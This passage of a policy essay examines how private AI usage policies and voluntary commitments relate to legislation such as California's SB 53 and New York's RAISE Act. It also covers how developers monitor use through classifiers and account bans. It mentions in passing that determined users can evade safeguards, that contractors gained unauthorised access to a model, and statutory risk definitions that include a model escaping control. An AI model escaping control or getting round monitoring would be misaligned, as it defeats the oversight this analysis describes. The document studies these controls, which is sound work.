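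Films are a clearer test because the Supreme Court did not treat them as protected speech between 1915 and 1952, so governments could censor them. The studios formed an association in 1922 to improve the industry's reputation, and from 1934 they strictly enforced a common code on sex, crime and religion. Congress never created a national censor, but several states and cities ran their own censorship boards throughout the period, so the studios at most held off a federal law. They replaced the code with age ratings in 1968.

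Cigarette companies tried to avoid legislation by adopting their own rules, and failed. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. In April the companies announced an advertising code that forbade appeals to young people, with fines of up to $100,000. Congress nevertheless required a health warning on every packet in 1965, and in 1970 it banned cigarette advertising on radio and television.

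Under the pre-emption model, the code was probably inadequate because it dealt with the style of advertising while the public was worried about cancer, so a law still had nearly all of its value. The companies did better in the details of the 1965 act, which for several years barred federal regulators and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements. Chemical companies also failed to prevent legislation with Responsible Care. Congress tightened the federal limits on toxic air pollution in 1990, soon after the companies adopted it.

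### The White House commitments

The nearest American equivalent for AI dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can do and what they should not do. Most of the commitments concern the conduct of developers, not customers.

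The administration presented the commitments as an interim measure, not a replacement for law. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to honour them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* reported that they were meant to address risks immediately, before a longer push for laws in Congress. According to VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*, the Senate planned substantial work on AI legislation that autumn, starting with a crash course for senators.

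The voluntary commitments served as a stopgap, but they did not lead to a federal statute. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress passed no law on substantially the same issues in between. The commitments outlasted the order because nobody withdrew them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. Klyman, who had compared the 30 usage policies, was one of the researchers. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

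The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged about 45%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights.

A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Some high scores also mean little, since companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking. The study therefore measured how much of the programme an outsider could verify. In terms of the pre-emption model, the public was offered 4 and could confirm receiving about 2.

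Every company except Apple publicly reported which uses of its models were inappropriate. But only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, published enough to show that they had empowered the trust and safety teams that would normally enforce usage policies. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the uncertainty on the programme's design, because the White House had created no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

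It is unclear whether the commitments reduced the demand for a law. It is hard to find a member of Congress who cited them as a reason not to legislate, and partisan disagreement and the fear of falling behind China could by themselves explain the lack of a statute. But the commitments gave the administration something to announce while Congress did nothing, and they set no deadline for a law. That resembles the delay Egorov and Harstad predicted, although it doesn't prove that their mechanism caused it.

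### The Paris Call and its missing signatories

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, and promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. The signatories also promised outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts to one another about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the agreement is too weak.

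The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of AI alone, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

If officials react to the Paris Call as they did to the scenarios in the experiments, the absence of Google and Meta should make it less likely to prevent legislation. Officials are unlikely to overlook their absence, because Google is one of the three leading developers and Meta's models are among the best-known open-weight ones. The Call might still delay a law in one of the countries that signed it, if ministers there feel they have already acted. It is only a few weeks old, so there is no evidence on that yet.

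### What opponents of bills argued

In the most prominent American fight over AI legislation so far, opponents mostly made arguments other than that companies were already handling the matter. One would expect them to rely on that argument if private rules were replacing AI laws.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that Congress, not individual states, should regulate such risks. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objected that the bill relied on testing standards that did not yet exist. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and warning that it could give the public a false sense of security.

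The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, used the voluntary commitments to defend it, replying to OpenAI that the bill only asked large developers to do what they had already promised. Such promises can pre-empt a law by making it less valuable, but here they also made one politically easier to pass, since a company that has publicly promised to test its models can hardly argue that testing is impossible or ruinous.

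On the public record, opponents of legislation have relied much less on usage policies and voluntary commitments than the pre-emption model would suggest. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems mainly because technical standards were late. Supporters of a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws complained in 2025 of a patchwork of conflicting rules, and the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. Companies may say different things to legislators in private, so this evidence does not rule out substitution.

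### Why a leading company may want a law

Some developers have asked for regulation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Anthropic endorsed a California bill on frontier models in 2025, arguing that without it developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the bill would put them on equal terms.

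A developer with a strict usage policy can benefit from a law that imposes the same rule on its rivals. Suppose one developer makes landlords check every tenant ranking, which costs a screening firm $5 per application in staff time. If a rival developer has no such rule, the screening firm has a reason to switch. A statute that requires the check of everyone removes the rival's advantage and costs the strict developer almost nothing.

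Critics suspect that such companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford. That can be true even of a good rule. A licensing system with a large fixed cost would favour OpenAI over a start-up, while the cost of a duty to review tenant rankings would rise roughly in proportion to the number of applications each landlord received.

The same company can reasonably try both strategies. It will prefer private rules as long as they are cheap and its competitors follow them. Once a serious competitor refuses, the rules become less effective at preventing a law, as the survey experiments suggest, and the companies that still follow them are left with higher costs. Those companies then have more to gain from legislation.

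AI developers are likely to reach that point sooner than game publishers did, because no company can exclude a developer that openly releases its weights without a usage policy. Console makers could exclude anyone who refused to have a game rated.

### The antitrust limit

Companies could try to achieve full participation by agreement, but US federal antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional code that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too unsafe, and left any exceptions to Congress.

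Each developer may write its own usage policy or copy a competitor's, but the legal risk begins when several developers agree on what they will all refuse to sell. For example, a joint rule against serving certain landlords could look like a boycott. Industries can lawfully set common safety standards, but they have to be careful about who takes part and how the standard affects competitors.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the company behind Grok on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Courts normally want evidence of an actual agreement, and executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one. The suit also concerns the pace of development, not usage policies. But even if the case is weak, it may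 make lawyers nervous about joint promises.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for one.

American law is much more tolerant of competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule than of competitors who agree on one privately. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected such lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the companies hope to harm their rivals. In 1969 the cigarette companies offered to jointly stop advertising on radio and television, but wanted an antitrust exemption first. Congress imposed the ban by statute instead. Similarly, AI developers could safely campaign together for a law on tenant rankings, but they might be sued for a private agreement with the same terms.

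## How are private rules absorbed into statutes, and what changes when they are?

Companies have often written rules on a subject before a legislature takes it up, and legislatures commonly use those rules in five ways. A law can refer to a private standard and make it binding. It can presume that a company that follows the standard has complied with the law. It can require companies to publish their own rules, to follow the rules they publish, or to check on their business partners. All five methods are older than AI, and legislators writing AI laws have so far used some much more than others.

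### Making a private standard binding

Fire insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories, which opened in Chicago in the 1890s to test electrical equipment. It wrote its own safety standards and let manufacturers put its label on products that passed. When Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, it gave the Labor Department two years to turn existing industry standards into regulations without the usual public procedure. The department's new safety agency accepted electrical equipment that a nationally recognised laboratory had approved, and named Underwriters Laboratories and one other as examples. An employer who used unapproved equipment had mostly risked trouble with his insurer before, but now he could be breaking federal law.

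Other laboratories objected that the government was advertising two of their competitors. In 1988, after one of them sued, the agency dropped the names and set up a procedure through which any qualified laboratory could gain recognition. About twenty laboratories are now recognized.

Nevada used a bolder version of the same method for payment cards. Since 2010, the state has required merchants who accept cards to comply with the current version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the big card companies wrote and had already imposed on merchants by contract. The card companies therefore change Nevada's law whenever they revise their standard. American federal agencies can adopt only a particular edition of a private standard, and need a new regulation to adopt the next one.

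The nearest AI case is Colorado's exclusion for general-purpose chatbots, which depends partly on whether an acceptable use policy prohibits certain decisions. As in Nevada, a private company can affect the statute's reach by editing its own document. But Colorado does not order anyone to obey the policy. If it fully copied Nevada's method, the Denver landlord would have to follow the developer's usage policy as the developer changed it, and it is hard to imagine a legislature giving one company that much control over housing.

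### When following a standard counts as compliance

Nevada also rewards merchants who follow the card standard. If thieves steal customers' data from a compliant merchant, the merchant does not owe damages unless it was grossly negligent or acted intentionally. The European Union has a similar arrangement for many products, such as toys. Authorities presume that a manufacturer has met the legal requirements if it followed an officially listed European standard, unless they can show otherwise.

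European legislators declined to extend this treatment to forest certificates. The EU Timber Regulation, which applied from March 2013, banned the sale of illegally logged wood and required importers to assess the risk that their wood was illegal. An importer could count a Forest Stewardship Council certificate as evidence of low risk, but still had to do the assessment and could be liable if the wood turned out to be illegal. Only certain official documents, such as export licences issued under treaties with the EU, were conclusive proof that wood was legal. The regulation's replacement, a 2023 deforestation law that legislators have repeatedly postponed, treats private certificates in much the same way. This caution seems sensible given the fire at the certified factory in Karachi.

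The EU AI Act also presumes compliance, but only for companies that follow official European standards, which are late. For developers of general-purpose models, a voluntary Code of Practice fills the gap. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies and campaigners, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the developers' duties began. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, although it does not create a formal presumption. Companies that do not sign have to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their duties. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, nevertheless call the Code decisive for signatories because it specifies what they have to do and when.

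Most leading Western developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

California has a weaker version, SB 813. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the law creates a class of government-approved auditors whom developers may choose to hire. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, which is roughly how Europe treats a forest certificate.

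### A duty to publish

In 2003, California passed a law requiring commercial websites that collect personal information from its residents to post a privacy policy. The law left companies largely free to use the information as they chose, as long as they disclosed how they used it.

The AI Act treats usage policies similarly, but the main readers are officials and business customers. Annex XI lists what a developer of a general-purpose model must put in its technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. Annex XII lists what the developer must give to companies that build the model into their own products. Both lists include the acceptable use policies that apply to the model. On the standard form that accompanies the Code of Practice, the developer provides a link to the policy or a copy of it, or states that it has none.

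A developer could therefore satisfy this part of the act with a very short policy or none, and, as Klyman noted, it need not enforce any policy it has. The duty still has some practical value. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that signatories of the Code must keep old versions of their documentation for ten years and answer a customer's request within 14 days. A regulator investigating a tenant-screening product could find out which rules the developer had given the software firm at the time, even if it had since rewritten them.

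The act exempts developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence from supplying these documents, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. This exemption covers many of the developers that have the least control over their users.

The Code does require one clause, a ban on users infringing copyright. Signatories promise to include it in their usage policy or equivalent terms, and those that release open-source models must mention it in the accompanying documents. Tellingly, the clause protects publishers and film studios, which are well organised, and the Code requires no similar clause to protect tenants.

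### A duty to keep one's own rules

The 2003 California law also made it an offence for a website operator to break its own privacy policy, if it did so knowingly or through significant negligence. France applied the idea to human rights and the environment in 2017. French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" for preventing serious harm by themselves, their subsidiaries and their suppliers. Anyone with a legitimate interest can give the company three months' notice and then ask a court to order compliance. A union sued La Poste, the postal company, after finding undocumented workers at subcontractors, and in December 2023 a Paris court ruled that the company's plan was too vague and ordered it to produce a proper map of its risks.

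California brought this approach to AI with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law builds on developers' safety frameworks by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must address ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights and the company's internal use of its own models, but the developer decides what to promise on each. If a developer breaks its framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

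New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended version was signed on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The amendment moved the act much closer to California's law. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

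The table compares the two state laws with the EU's rules for the most capable models. The thresholds refer to the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Normally 10^25 operations or more; the Commission can add others |
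| Who needs a framework | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Every signatory with such a model |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Varies with severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What happens to the usage policy | The developer lists general use restrictions in a public report | The same | The developer documents it for the AI Office and business customers |
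| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

The state penalties are small. A million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that needs a framework, and a much smaller share for the leading developers, though a company could commit several violations. Both states also apply these penalties only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold still has to publish a report and disclose incidents, but neither law sets a fine if it doesn't.

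New York has some tools that California lacks. The text published by the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator, paid for by the large developers, that can write further rules.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the law that most closely resembles certification. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, since a developer is unlikely to run separate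 safety programmes for different states.

### Why frameworks and not usage policies

The state laws turn safety frameworks into legal duties, but for usage policies they require little more than a list of the developer's general restrictions.

One is the kind of harm the legislators had in mind. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by the model without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping control. Unfairly rejecting fifty-nine tenants falls far short of this definition. Legislators have generally dealt with more ordinary misuse subject by subject, as Colorado did with housing.

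Frameworks are also easier to write into statutes than usage policies are, because a framework consists largely of statements about what the developer will do, and a statute can simply tell the developer to comply. Most of a usage policy tells customers what they must not do. Anthropic can comply with a rule that landlords must review tenant rankings only by enforcing it, and a duty to enforce would raise the question of how much checking is enough. A state can also inspect a handful of large developers far more easily than millions of users.

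The legislatures also said they were building on existing practice. California found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York repeated this finding almost word for word. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what the big companies already claimed to do. Usage policies were just as widespread, but they differed so much that legislatures had less of a common practice to codify.

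Politics probably mattered as well. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of nine sets of rules, found that the modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed.

Part of a usage policy could still gain legal force through the framework. For example, a developer's framework might list suspending users who seek help with biological weapons among its safeguards. If the company then knowingly left such accounts open, it would arguably be violating its framework, and California could seek a penalty. The ban on weapons would then be backed by statute, while the review rule for tenant rankings would remain purely contractual.

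### Checking business partners

A law that made developers responsible for their customers' conduct would look more like supply chain due diligence laws. Germany's law, in force since 2023, requires companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country to look for human rights and certain environmental risks in their own operations and at their direct suppliers. If they find risks, they must, among other things, get suppliers to agree by contract to meet the company's expectations, and check that the suppliers comply. This essentially turns the supplier code of conduct from a voluntary measure into a legal requirement. Large companies risk fines of up to 2% of turnover.

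The European Union adopted a directive on the same subject in 2024 and began to scale it back within a year. The directive was originally due to apply from 2027 to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. After a revision in early 2026, it covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, which have until July 2029 to comply. Legislators also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability and the duty to adopt climate plans, but kept the basic duty to identify and address harm in the supply chain. In Germany, the cabinet approved a bill in September 2025 to abolish companies' reporting duty and limit fines to serious violations.

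Even the original directive would not have covered a European landlord like the one in Denver. It covers a company's suppliers and some businesses that distribute, transport or store its products, but not what customers do with those products. A large enough AI developer might have to ask who made its chips, but it would not have to ask whether landlords use its model to choose tenants.

No American or European AI law yet includes a general requirement that developers vet their customers. SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out computing power to, among other things, identify customers who might be training a very large model, but the governor vetoed the bill. The closest requirement in force is probably China's, under which developers must act against users who break the law.

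### The threat of federal pre-emption

A federal law could displace the state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order also set up a litigation task force and threatened some states' federal funding. But a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so his officials have to persuade a court that the statute is invalid or Congress to override it.

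Members of Congress have drafted at least two bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group criticised that draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that emerged in September. In exchange for overriding state laws, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

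Neither draft has become law, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to start in January. The Senate draft would replace the states' rules with ones that are stronger in at least some respects. If Congress instead pre-empted the states' rules without imposing similar duties, developers' safety frameworks would again be voluntary promises.

### Promises that the law already enforces

American law has long prohibited companies from deceiving consumers, and a company that publishes a voluntary promise and doesn't keep it may be breaking that law. The Federal Trade Commission does not need a statute on the subject of the promise, but it generally has to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions.

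Privacy policies are the best-known example. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook accepted an order to stop misleading them. The commission later found Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The amount was unusual, but the sequence is typical, because the commission can usually get a fine only after a company has broken an earlier order.

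Nike faced a similar claim over its suppliers. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued the company under state false advertising laws for allegedly making false statements about working conditions in the factories. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected the statements as part of a public debate. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that they were commercial speech, which a state can punish if it is false or misleading. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million, which went mainly to factory monitoring and worker programmes, and no court decided whether the statements were true.

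This kind of law fits usage policies imperfectly, again because most of their sentences are addressed to customers. When Anthropic prohibits a landlord from acting on an unreviewed ranking, it does not promise that landlords will obey. But some passages describe the developer's own conduct. OpenAI promises to hear appeals, for example, and routinely discarding them could well be deceptive. A tenant-screening firm that advertised human review and didn't provide it would be at even greater legal risk.

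A company can avoid liability by promising less, for example by replacing "will" with "may". Suppose one developer promises to check every housing customer each quarter but checks only 75% of them, while its competitor promises nothing and checks nobody. Only the first has made a false statement. After the Kasky ruling, Nike withheld its corporate responsibility report for 2002 and cited the ruling as a reason.

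SB 53 partly solves this problem. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, and it requires them to publish something on all ten topics, but what they publish can still be vague. A developer that commits to delaying a release under precise conditions can violate its framework in ways that a developer with a loosely worded one cannot. Kwon and Casper point out that the California and New York laws also leave important terms undefined, such as how "extensively" a company must use a model internally before it has to review the risks.

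### What a rule gains and loses

The most obvious change is that somebody outside the company can enforce the rule. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety framework might have faced bad publicity or perhaps a deception case. Now it also faces a specific penalty, but only the attorney general can seek it in California. New York's act expressly creates no private right to sue, so in either state a person injured by a model would have to sue under other law.

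The enforcers also need to find out about violations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper are more sceptical about verification because they found no independent mechanism for it in either the California or the New York law. Developers send the states summaries of the risks from internal use, not the underlying test data.

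California nearly required outside audits. A July 2025 analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 53 with annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors would be available. Legislators removed the audits before the final vote. The law instead relies partly on employees. It protects staff who work on serious risks if they report violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. Illinois will require audits, but the developer will hire the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. In September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and on placing auditors inside companies, according to Moses.

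Absorbing private rules into statutes can improve or worsen public access to them. SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks on their websites but lets them redact trade secrets and security details. Reports of serious incidents are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries. The EU's documentation duties give the public no right to see a usage policy, although most developers publish theirs.

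Under the older method of incorporating standards by reference, people sometimes had to pay to read the law, because private bodies sold the standards and claimed copyright in them even after governments had made them binding. Courts have become less tolerant of this. In 2023 an American federal appeals court allowed a non-profit to post such standards online for free, and in 2024 the EU's highest court ordered the Commission to give access to four standards on toy safety.

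Once a private rule becomes law, revising it usually takes longer, because a legislature or agency has to act. The federal workplace rule on flammable liquids still rests largely on a private fire code from 1969, which its publisher has revised many times since. Legislators writing AI laws have tried to avoid this delay by leaving the details to companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

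But that flexibility also lets a developer weaken a promise it is about to break. Under SB 53, a developer can still rewrite its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state can then enforce only the new version. The parts the legislature fixed, such as the 10^26 threshold, are harder to change. From 2027, a California agency will recommend updates to these definitions every year, but they will take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

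There is also a risk that the habits of the leading companies become the legal standard. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the consensus will mostly be that of companies already in the market. Anthropic, one of those companies, published a proposal for transparency rules during the debates over the state bills. CSIS was surprised to find that, unlike all the other rules it compared, the proposal had no requirements for protecting model weights. The states did include such requirements, so they did not simply copy Anthropic's proposal.

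Writing common practice into law also has benefits for competition. Brookings thinks that SB 53 levels the playing field, and the revenue threshold spares smaller companies the most expensive duties. The danger to competition is greater if a law later names particular standards or approved auditors, as the workplace safety agency did with its two laboratories. Their competitors needed a lawsuit and most of two decades to get equal treatment.

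## How much of the use of AI models can developers monitor?

A rule in a usage policy has little force, with or without a statute behind it, unless somebody notices when a customer breaks it. Developers have one big advantage over Nike's factory inspectors. Every request to a hosted model passes through servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs, so developers can often read what a customer asks for. They usually can't see what the customer does with the answer, and they can't see how people use a model they have downloaded.

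### From request to appeal

Suppose an engineer at the Denver landlord's screening firm asks Claude Fable 5 to look for security flaws in the firm's login page. Anthropic's usage policy permits this because the system's owner has authorised it. But a thief could send the same request about somebody else's site.

Classifiers, separate AI systems that sort text into categories, check requests as they arrive. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and the user can see that this has happened. A user who has done nothing wrong may therefore get a worse answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports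 that Anthropic is trying to reduce such false alarms but won't abandon its aggressive filtering.

One flag is weak evidence against an account. According to Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to API customers, whose own software sends requests straight to the model, depend on how much violating behaviour the company sees across the whole account. This makes sense statistically, because if a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, a firm that sends 1,000 harmless requests a day has a 63% chance of at least one false flag each day. But this approach can make a single serious violation hard to spot in a busy account.

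Human investigators can look at an account's history and compare it with other accounts, and they also get tips. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both automated detection and reports from users. The company's summary of its voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2026) lists an email address for safety problems and paid rewards for people who find security flaws.

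If the investigators conclude that the firm has broken the policy, they can impose anything from a warning to a permanent ban. Anthropic can also suspend a whole organisation for unusual activity, so the engineer's colleagues may lose access too, even if their own records are clean. To appeal a ban, the user has to log in to the banned account and fill in a form. According to the help page, replies are taking longer than normal, which could be expensive for a firm whose product stops working in the meantime.

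Determined users can evade all of these safeguards.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an excellent classifier will mostly flag innocent people if violators are rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning a serious crime. A classifier that catches 99% of violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 violators and about 1,000 innocent people.

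*true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99*

*false alarms = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000*

*share of alarms that are right = 99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%*

If the developer banned every flagged account automatically, about ten of every eleven banned customers would be innocent. It would do better to have people check the flagged accounts first. The classifier reduces the number of accounts to check from a million to about 1,100. At 20 minutes each, one investigator could check them in about nine weeks, which a large company can easily afford.

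The result depends heavily on how common the violation is. If 10,000 of the million accounts were violators, the same classifier would produce 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so 91% of its flags would be right. Automatic bans therefore make more sense for mass-produced spam accounts than for suspected bomb-makers. The developer also has to consider how much harm a mistake would do, since closing a business account may ruin the customer, while sending one harmless question to a weaker model is only an annoyance.

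A second automated check could help, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two were independent and equally accurate, 98 violators and one innocent customer would fail both. But two classifiers might easily misread the engineer's request in the same way.

### When a ban deters

A customer who thinks only about money will obey a rule if breaking it would cost more, on average, than it brings in:

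*chance of detection × cost of the sanction > gain from the violation*

Suppose the screening firm handles 20,000 applications a year and could save $5 on each, or $100,000 in total, by skipping the human review that Anthropic requires. If losing Claude would cost the firm $500,000 in new software and lost business, the threat of a ban deters it only if it thinks its chance of losing access is above 20%. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is $5,000, far less than the $100,000 it would save.

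Deterrence depends not only on the chance that the developer detects a violation but also on the chance that it then acts. Developers may be less likely to act against a customer who pays a lot. For someone with a $20 subscription, a ban is a weak penalty. A fraudster who expects to steal $500 before Anthropic closes the account will go ahead even if closure is certain, because a new subscription costs only another $20. Closing the account still interrupts the fraud, but it doesn't deter the fraudster from trying again.

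The condition leaves out people who follow rules without weighing the consequences, as many corporate customers probably do. It also leaves out false alarms, which weaken deterrence a little because customers who might lose their accounts even if they follow the rules have less reason to follow them.

### Six ways to reach a model

A developer's chance of detecting a violation depends on how the customer accesses the model. The table describes the usual arrangements, but individual contracts differ.

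| Channel | What the developer can normally see | What it normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Conversations, uploaded files, account and payment details | What the person does outside the app |
| Direct API | Requests, answers and patterns across the customer's account | Who the customer's own users are |
| Zero-retention contract | Requests while the model is answering them, and the results of automated checks | Past conversations, which it has agreed not to keep |
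| Cloud resale | Whatever its contract with the cloud company provides for | Often the customer's identity and the text |
| Government or on-premises system | Whatever the operator agrees to report | Most or all of the traffic |
| Downloaded weights | Public complaints and published products | Every request |

Anthropic can observe the Denver landlord most easily if the landlord uses the consumer app. If the landlord uses the screening firm's software instead, Anthropic sees requests from the firm and may not be able to tell one landlord from another. Anthropic would then have to ask the firm to investigate.

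Businesses with confidential material, such as law firms and hospitals, have good reasons to want zero retention. Under zero retention, an automated classifier can still check each request as it comes in, but investigators can't go back and read an account's history, so account-level review loses most of its value. Anthropic seems to have found zero retention too risky for its strongest public model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* lists mandatory data retention among the conditions of the Fable 5 release.

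Sales through cloud companies make it harder to say who is responsible for monitoring use. Klyman noted that developers' custom contracts with cloud companies often restrict use, but that outsiders can't tell how much those contracts change the published policy. Detection can also depend on how a model is sold. Anthropic, for example, says it compares uploads with known images of child abuse on its "first-party services", meaning the ones it runs itself.

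A government or company that runs a model inside its own network can prevent the developer from seeing any of its use. This is normal on classified networks, where Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon arose. If a user has downloaded the model's weights, even a developer that learns of a violation has no account to close, and its claim under the licence may be weak.

Developers can also overlook some of their own channels. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had no filters for biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The company admitted that its earlier safety report had not treated these platforms as a source of risk, and raised its estimate of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low. In April it learned, only from an outsider, that a few contractors had obtained a key to models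 beyond their assigned work. They could have accessed Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### Harms that leave no transcript

Better access to conversations would do little to help developers monitor compliance with many of the rules in a usage policy, because those rules cover what users do outside the conversation. For example, a landlord who uses a model to rank applicants has to review the ranking and tell applicants about the AI. The landlord could type that a colleague has reviewed everything, and neither the model nor an investigator could check whether that was true.

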